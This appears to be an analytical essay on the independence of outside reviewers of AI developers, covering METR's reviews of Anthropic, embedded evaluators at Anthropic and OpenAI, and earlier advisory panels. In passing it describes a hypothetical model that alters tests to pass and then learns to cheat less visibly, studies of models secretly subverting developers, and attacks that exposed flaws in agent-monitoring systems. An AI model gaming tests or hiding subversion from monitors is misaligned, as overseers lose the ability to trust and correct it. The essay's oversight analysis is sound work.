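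METR recommended that people read the original. Publishing both versions is good practice, because a company that corrects its report during a review may otherwise appear never to have made the mistake. The corrections were also the easy ones, since Anthropic could fix the wording in an afternoon, but a better survey would have required asking its staff again.

The review began on 6 March 2026. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after 19 days and a full draft after 39. It published the review on 8 May, after 63 days, more than twice the 30-day target in the current policy. By then Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR had most of its objections ready within three weeks, so a reviewer in a hurry could publish a list of disagreements first and the full analysis later.

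The trust had no say in choosing METR for this review. It gained the power to approve reviewers two days after METR sent Anthropic the final versions.

METR had twice reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged that it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 because Anthropic was revising the text.

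The sabotage reviews partly concerned what a model would choose to do, while the February R&D review concerned what it was able to do. METR can measure ability with its own tests, so it could fill some of the gaps in Anthropic's evidence. It has less evidence of its own to rely on when a company's argument depends on a model's intentions.

### The August report

METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the risk that a model would pursue harmful aims of its own while doing important work, and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November as part of a much larger investigation.

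| | February report: automated R&D | August report: misalignment | August report: automated R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 8 May 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| What METR saw | The report, a private supplement and material from an earlier review | Anthropic's internal version of the report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto or redact | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |
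| Redactions | None | None | Most of the key evidence in METR's accompanying assessment |

In its November review, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It published the review 113 days after 15 July. A new Risk Report is due every three to six months, so a review that takes this long may appear at about the same time as the next report.

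In the accompanying investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If Anthropic agreed with her, it would meet the first condition for a mandatory review. This gives Anthropic a reason to disagree, so somebody else should decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

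Readers can't properly check METR's estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers speed up too. The second reason is serious, because a review that helped everyone accelerate would increase the risk it was meant to assess. But it justifies withholding the evidence only from the public. Anthropic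 could still show the evidence to a second reviewer, who could say whether METR had interpreted it reasonably.

### Does METR meet the criteria?

METR has the expertise for the sections on automated research and misalignment. Its criticisms of the staff survey fit Anthropic's first criterion. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR does not claim the same expertise in biology, so it made sense for Anthropic to send that chapter to SecureBio.

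METR's incentives to be candid are mixed. It takes no payment for risk assessments, so losing Anthropic as a partner would not directly reduce its revenue. But it would lose free tokens and access to unreleased models, and its reputation partly depends on studying those models. METR therefore depends on the developers, though not "entirely", so it passes the test as written.

Anthropic's veto made this worse. The company never used it on the February report or on the misalignment section of the August one, and it made no redactions to either review. METR made minor changes to the misalignment review after comments from Anthropic, but said that its conclusions stayed the same. Even an unused veto can affect a review, though, if the reviewers leave out criticism they expect the company to block. METR wanted Anthropic to have only the power to redact future reviews, not to veto them. Some METR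 staff have had employee-like access since October, under terms that give Anthropic no veto over findings about risk.

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. Its disclosures mention social ties and shared offices. Anthropic's rule allows those ties unless they involve relatives, partners or housemates of the reviewers or their managers. That seems too permissive in such a small field. METR could name the reviewers who have close friends at Anthropic and have someone else lead the review of any section those friends worked on.

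Anthropic also chose METR. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that developers select their own evaluators. The trust's approval only partly addresses this concern, because the trust can reject a candidate but can't appoint one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the think tank GovAI, raises the more basic problem that Risk Reports still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. Even a reviewer with no conflicts of interest would work mostly from material that Anthropic had collected.

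### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 SE Gyges published the post "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?" Another writer, Kevin Bass, claimed that METR's funding gave it a conflict of interest as an evaluator and called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that his post drew nearly five million views but did not check his claims.

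Bass's argument begins with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved a stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in early 2025, and later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which could be worth more than $7 billion. Bass claims that this wealth helps to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that they support METR. He suggests that if METR's reviews reassured investors, Anthropic's shares would rise and there would be more money for METR.

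Several links in this chain are uncertain. Moskovitz says that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. If so, he has no personal motive, but the foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic's value rose. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which combine money from several donors.

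Even if Bass is right about the money, METR would not break Anthropic's rule, which covers a reviewer's own financial interests but not its donors'. This is a gap in the rule, because an evaluator that receives a large share of its budget from an Anthropic shareholder has a conflict of interest, whether or not the donor ever mentions a review. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing how much each large donor gives and asking each to declare any stake in a frontier developer.

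METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it goes easy on Anthropic. It found that the company's main evidence in February was inadequate, exposed a miscounted answer, and later disputed whether Anthropic was still below its own threshold. Critics can reply that METR still agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in both reviews of automated research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, similarly describes METR as questioning the August report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

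Three endorsements in a row are weak evidence of bias, because an honest reviewer would probably also agree if the risk really was low. Suppose an honest reviewer would endorse a correct low-risk finding nine times in ten, and a biased one would endorse it every time. Three endorsements in a row would then be only about 1.4 times as likely from the biased reviewer.

The published criticism is more informative, but not all of it counts equally. Some investors may have welcomed the alarming-sounding November finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled, which came out as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bass also accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to raise its value, so either an alarming or a reassuring review could fit his theory. The criticisms of the February survey are harder for him to explain, because a miscounted answer and a badly designed question were simply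 embarrassing.

METR has therefore shown that it will publish criticism of Anthropic's methods. It has not yet had to tell the public that one of Anthropic's models is too dangerous to use, and nobody knows how METR or Anthropic would behave if it did. Anthropic could prepare now by proposing a second reviewer whose donors are different from METR's and asking the trust to approve it. Anthropic would then give that reviewer the same unredacted evidence as METR.

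## Placing reviewers inside AI companies

Reviewers inside a company can look for evidence themselves instead of relying on what the company chooses to collect, but they also need its desks, its passes and the goodwill of its staff. Their independence depends largely on the terms they work under, and Anthropic and OpenAI offered quite different terms in autumn 2026.

### What tests of a finished model miss

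Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues that tests of the final version of a model can't adequately assess that risk. It wants third parties to examine the training run too, including copies of the model saved along the way, records of its attempts at tasks, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing code that passes a set of tests, and the model learns to pass by altering the tests. The developer notices and penalises this. The model may then stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat less visibly. An outsider who tested only the finished model could find no cheating in either case. Someone with the training records would know the model had cheated and could search the later stages of training for subtler cheating.

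Tests are also a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents working together. A reviewer inside the company can read what the company's agents did in real work, and so has less need to extrapolate from artificial tests.

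But access is of limited use without time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, which the magazine disclosed.)

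Longer visits have produced more specific results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

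According to Reuters, the team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The first two are unlikely to matter much. Architecture could matter a good deal, because a model's design affects how easily people can follow its reasoning and so catch it misbehaving. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its rivals might leak the design. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

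An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, described the same three categories as material that Anthropic could redact from METR's publications. The difference matters because a reviewer can base her conclusion on a design she isn't allowed to publish, but has to guess about one she can't see. A contract should therefore list separately what reviewers can't see and what they can't publish.

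METR doesn't need permission to publish, and Anthropic can't veto its findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

These terms are much better than the veto that Anthropic held over METR's earlier reviews. Still, redactions can leave a conclusion intact but almost impossible to check, as with METR's November assessment. Readers of a public objection would learn that the two sides disagree, but not who is right. The two sides could settle the dispute by letting a retired judge or another trusted outsider see the disputed passage and rule on it within a week.

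The embedded team also works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets. The caution is understandable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

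The separation prevents most of METR from checking the team's reasoning. The six may also spend more time with Anthropic's staff than with their own colleagues. METR should ask for at least one person who is not based at Anthropic to have the same access, so that this person can read the team's drafts.

Six people can't cover everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some things unreviewed. He may be too pessimistic, since the team doesn't have to read everything to find a serious problem. But its reports should state which parts of the company it examined, or readers may assume it found no problems in the rest.

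Most evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights than METR. The company is developing three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (includes SecureBio) | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| 3 (METR only, as of October) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

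New evaluators start with fewer rights while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. That is reasonable for a short trial. But evaluators who hope to gain more rights have a reason to be agreeable, so Anthropic should publish the requirements for gaining them and how long a trial can last.

METR's terms apparently came from hard bargaining. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly softened its position in some of its talks. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over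 their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

The same report described two other measures under discussion: letting company employees observe the embedded teams, and requiring evaluators not to work inside two companies at once. A ban on overlapping work seems acceptable, although it would stop one person from comparing two companies' safeguards firsthand. Observers are a worse idea, because an employee is unlikely to speak freely to a reviewer while a colleague takes notes. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

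### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find flaws, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. METR uses its own funding for embedded work, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the importance and urgency of the work.

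Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, and it can hire on a scale that a small nonprofit can't. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic isn't exclusive and that it will do similar work for other developers.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter appeared the same day. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wanted embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Accenture meets the letter's condition on ownership, since no frontier developer owns it, and nobody has suggested that its pay depends on what it finds. But its joint business group with Anthropic seems to break the condition on other significant business.

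That condition matters more for Accenture than the evaluation fee does. Even if Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years all went to Accenture in fees, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture would easily pass a test based on the share of its income from one client. But it helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and if a finding that Claude was unsafe led customers to cancel their projects, it could lose far more than the fee. Faculty is also much smaller than its parent, so its managers may depend on the Anthropic contract more than the group's accounts suggest.

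Accenture's work still has value. If Faculty finds a way around a safeguard, anyone with access can repeat the attack and see that it works. If Faculty doesn't find one, the result is harder to interpret, because a firm with something to lose may not have tried very hard. Anthropic could ask an evaluator with no business ties to repeat a random sample of the tests that Claude passed. It should also keep Accenture away from questions that depend mostly on judgement, such as whether the company has kept its safety commitments.

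### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors for what it called the first phase. It offers them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Depending on the assessment, these resources include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

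| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of its models | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
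| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has published the most detail. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, about 500 working days in total. The three Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 working days on site between them. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Checking these claims separately is useful because a record without attempted subversion would be much less reassuring if the model could hide an attempt.

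Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms resemble those of the second tier at Anthropic.

The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's account may be the only evidence of how managers responded to a warning. OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo meets, and can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

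METR's plans are less settled. OpenAI said it "intends" to carry out two assessments with METR, and had only a preliminary agreement on the one about monitoring. METR could set its own priorities within the chosen training run. However, METR had said in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed.

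Goodfire may be closer to a contractor than a reviewer. OpenAI wants it to help debug training runs, and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish some. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence of independence. But an evaluator's shareholders could still benefit if a developer made another offer, so a review body should treat possible takeovers as a financial stake.

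The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked four good assessors and deserves some credit because nobody forced it to. But he argues that these terms don't fulfil Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic, since employee-level access would let evaluators pursue any line of inquiry. He also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary document that AI executives signed on 29 September, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He thinks this looks like a retreat, but hopes the agreements will lead to something better.

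He is right about the access. An employee can usually open a document that nobody selected for her and ask a colleague what it means, and OpenAI's assessors mostly can't. OpenAI's best defence is that this is only a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company plans further embedded work in the longer term. This would be more credible if OpenAI gave a date by which at least one assessor would have the access Altman promised.

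The agreements also show why an evaluator's independence isn't enough. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, sets conditions on ownership, business ties and pay. Those conditions don't stop a developer from choosing what an independent evaluator sees.

### Employees who talk to reviewers

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, the two former evaluators, lost their jobs at OpenAI around the start of October, along with a third safety employee, Jasmine Wang. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

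Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. Wang did not describe her own conversation with OpenAI in the same way, but warned that remaining staff would now be afraid to work closely with outside safety groups.

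OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a note published on 9 October. They repeated that all three had broken the company's rules on sensitive information, and added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the former employees had described. They denied that OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it would continue to work with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the note in full.

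Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts that the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. An employee may also have sincerely thought a disclosure was part of his job even though it broke a written policy. Korbak and Balesni, both former employees, worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and six weeks later OpenAI announced plans for two more assessments with METR.

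The effect on other staff is the same whoever was right. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. An engineer who has seen this happen may answer a reviewer's questions as briefly as possible, without the reviewer knowing what she left out.

A good agreement would list in writing, before the first interview, what employees may share with the reviewers, and let them share anything on the list without asking a manager. If the company wanted to discipline someone over contact with a reviewer, an outside lawyer would first check whether the disclosure was allowed. The reviewers would learn when the company removed one of their main contacts, and could publish that fact. These terms would prevent arguments about whether ordinary cooperation counted as a leak, but they would not protect someone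 who sent model weights to a friend.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic accepts that the comparison isn't perfect.

The main difference is that federal bank examiners have legal authority. They can inspect all the affairs of a US national bank and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime, and regulators can order a bank to stop unsafe practices. The bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't make them leave. METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation, so it has none of these powers.

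In the White House Accord, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but a company that broke the pledge would face embarrassment rather than a penalty. By contrast, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A court can order OpenAI to produce documents for that case, while the company's four assessors can only request them.

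Developers may be able to end a review that is going badly. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could withdraw at any time. A promise not to veto findings is worth less if the company can remove the reviewers before they find anything. Future agreements should require a company that withdraws to give several months' notice and a public explanation, and should let reviewers publish what they have found by the time they leave.

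Bank examiners' reports on individual banks are usually confidential, but an embedded evaluator like METR can tell the public what it finds. This partly makes up for its lack of legal power. But publicity works only if customers, investors or governments respond to it, and they may not respond to a technical finding when much of the evidence is missing.

Bank examiners also sometimes grow too close to the banks, even though they have legal authority over them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study its supervision of banks. His 2009 report criticised the New York Fed's examiners for deferring to the banks, and one supervisor described seeing "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job. These findings came from interviews at a single institution, so they can't show how common the problem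 was.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) provides stronger evidence. It compares state and federal supervisors who took turns examining the same US banks. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The state supervisors' leniency seemed to come partly from concern for the local economy and partly from having fewer resources. The study found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

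This suggests that a rule against taking a job with the developer, though sensible, would not address an important cause of leniency. Even METR staff who wanted nothing for themselves could come to believe that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and so hesitate to publish something that would help those rivals overtake it.

The obvious response is to rotate reviewers. If METR replaced two of its six people every six months, each would stay for 18 months, which is long enough to learn how the company works. It would be better still for two organisations to take turns, as the state and federal supervisors do, because a large gap between their findings would be informative. Apollo's published norms would help with financial conflicts, though not with reviewers' sympathy for the company. They require Apollo to recuse anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating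 it, and they rule out work that would misrepresent Apollo's research.

### Who should pay

The quickest way to fund embedded reviewers is for the company to pay a fee, which it can increase as the work grows. But it can also decline to renew the contract. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

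Philanthropy avoids that problem and already funds METR's embedded work. METR also took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. But donors may have stakes in the developers, as in the dispute over Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. They can also lose interest, and an evaluator that expects to stay inside a company for years needs funding for that whole time.

Governments could pay reviewers and give them a legal right to enter AI companies. This seems unlikely to happen soon in the US, where Trump has praised AI companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would have the government license independent verification organisations. Its sponsors are Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and OpenAI supports the licensing provision. Licensing could keep out incompetent evaluators, but it wouldn't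 by itself stop licensed evaluators from depending on the companies for money.

The best option is probably a levy that every frontier developer pays into a common fund, which then selects and pays the reviewers. Suppose five developers each had six embedded reviewers, and each reviewer cost $1 million a year, which is about twice METR's top advertised salary and so allows for overheads. The fund would need $30 million a year, less than a sixth of the average of $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its partnership with Accenture.

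A compulsory levy would need legislation, but the developers could start a voluntary fund now. Anthropic has said that money for embedded evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The signatories of the White House Accord could pay five years' nonrefundable contributions in advance, about $150 million in this example. A developer that disliked its first report could still refuse to let the reviewers back in, but it would save no money by doing so.

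## Protecting a panel from those who appoint it

A common fund would stop a developer from cutting off its reviewers' pay, but whoever convenes a panel may still choose its members, set its agenda or close it down. Recruiting better experts doesn't solve this, because the convener can dismiss them too.

### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) named eight members, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher and a former US diplomat. They were to meet four times that year to discuss hard issues such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary.

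Google's council, ATEAC, could only advise. One member, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, wrote afterwards that Google never meant it to have executive control. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she wrote that the council would have spent a whole day at its first meeting testing a draft policy on facial recognition.

That meeting never took place. Critics objected to the choice of members on the day of the announcement (MIT Technology Review, 2019). Most of the anger concerned Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned, saying the council was not the right forum for him (Business Insider). On 1 April, Google employees published an open letter in which they called James "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and asked the company to remove her (Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500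 employees eventually signed it. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

This was a dispute about values rather than conflicts of interest, and each side had a reasonable argument. Google wanted members who would disagree with its staff and with one another. The employees thought that someone who had campaigned against the rights of a vulnerable group should not advise on technology that might harm that group. The council had no procedure for settling the dispute, so the decision fell to the managers whose policies the council was supposed to criticise.

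The early sign was how little Google had published about the council. Its document (Google, 2019) contained one paragraph on the council's purpose and the members' biographies. It gave no selection criteria and no rules for removing anyone. Google did have criteria. It told Bryson that it had looked for forceful people who knew things the company didn't, but who would also listen. It hadn't told the public this, and it hadn't told members in good time who their colleagues would be.

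Publishing the criteria might not have satisfied the employees, but it would have given them something more specific to argue about than one person's reputation. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, criticised the missing criteria in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. She also doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of Google's research.

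### The panel that would have verified AGI

Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and some of its rights under their contract were due to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). At first, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI might make the claim too early. The two companies therefore agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such claim.

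OpenAI (2025) published the main terms on 28 October 2025. Several valuable rights depended on the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to sell access to its models through the Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.

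Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI earned $50 billion in a year, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion, so bringing the verdict forward by a year could have saved OpenAI about that much. (The real saving is harder to calculate, because the new terms also spread the payments over a longer period.)

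Later reports suggest that even more money was at stake. By May 2026, the companies had reportedly agreed to cap total payments at $38 billion, though Reuters could not verify this (Palyekar, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*). Fahrutdinov writes that the new terms would save OpenAI about $97 billion by 2030. Together, these figures imply that OpenAI had expected to pay roughly $135 billion.

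OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a yes and Microsoft from a no. A panel can still be fair when the two sides that appoint it want opposite results. In commercial arbitration, for example, each side often picks one arbitrator and those two pick a third. But the companies announced no such procedure. They said they would appoint the panel, but not who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

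OpenAI and Microsoft may have had a private definition of AGI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that an earlier contract reportedly defined it as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. A panel applying that test would have needed expertise in accounting more than in AI research.

Besides the missing criteria, another early sign of trouble was that neither chief executive seemed to think the question was worth asking. Two months before the agreement, Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed the idea of a company claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*.

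On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a revised contract under which its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement mentioned neither AGI nor the panel.

Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. He seems to be right about the revenue share and exclusivity, which were the main reasons for having the panel, but the announcement leaves unclear what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods.

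The companies were entitled to renegotiate, and there is no sign that they did so to suppress a verdict. But anyone who had hoped for an independent judgement on AGI had no say in the renegotiation, because the panel existed only to settle a question between two businesses. A new panel on AGI could now be more independent, since neither company would appear to gain or lose billions of dollars as a direct result of its answer.

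### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more power than Google's council had. According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), it can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe, or ask OpenAI to delay one until certain safeguards are in place. Altman left the committee in 2024, which made it look more independent. In October 2025, its role became part of the agreements under which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure its business.

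OpenAI promised in those agreements that safety decisions would come before financial considerations. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but not on the board of the company it controls. He can attend all of the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

All four of the committee's members in 2025 sat on OpenAI boards, so they were reviewing an organisation they helped to govern. OpenAI's foundation also owns part of the company, so a delayed release could reduce the value of its assets. Directors do have some advantages as reviewers, because they can demand information and managers can't ignore them the way Axon ignored its ethics board. But the committee is more like a company board's audit committee than an outside review body.

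Kolter also has relevant outside interests. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has publicly disclosed that he co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for security flaws. OpenAI has used Gray Swan's platform to test its own models. This work prepares him well to lead a safety committee, but it also means that a company he co-founded may benefit from OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI could address this by publishing what it pays Gray Swan and saying whether Kolter steps aside when the committee considers Gray Swan's results.

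The newest member is Paul Christiano, who helped develop a key method of training language models while he worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He joined the foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, and is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His old job gives him a professional stake, but he does not sound beholden to the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

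Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. This secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee has never needed to use its power or is afraid to use it.

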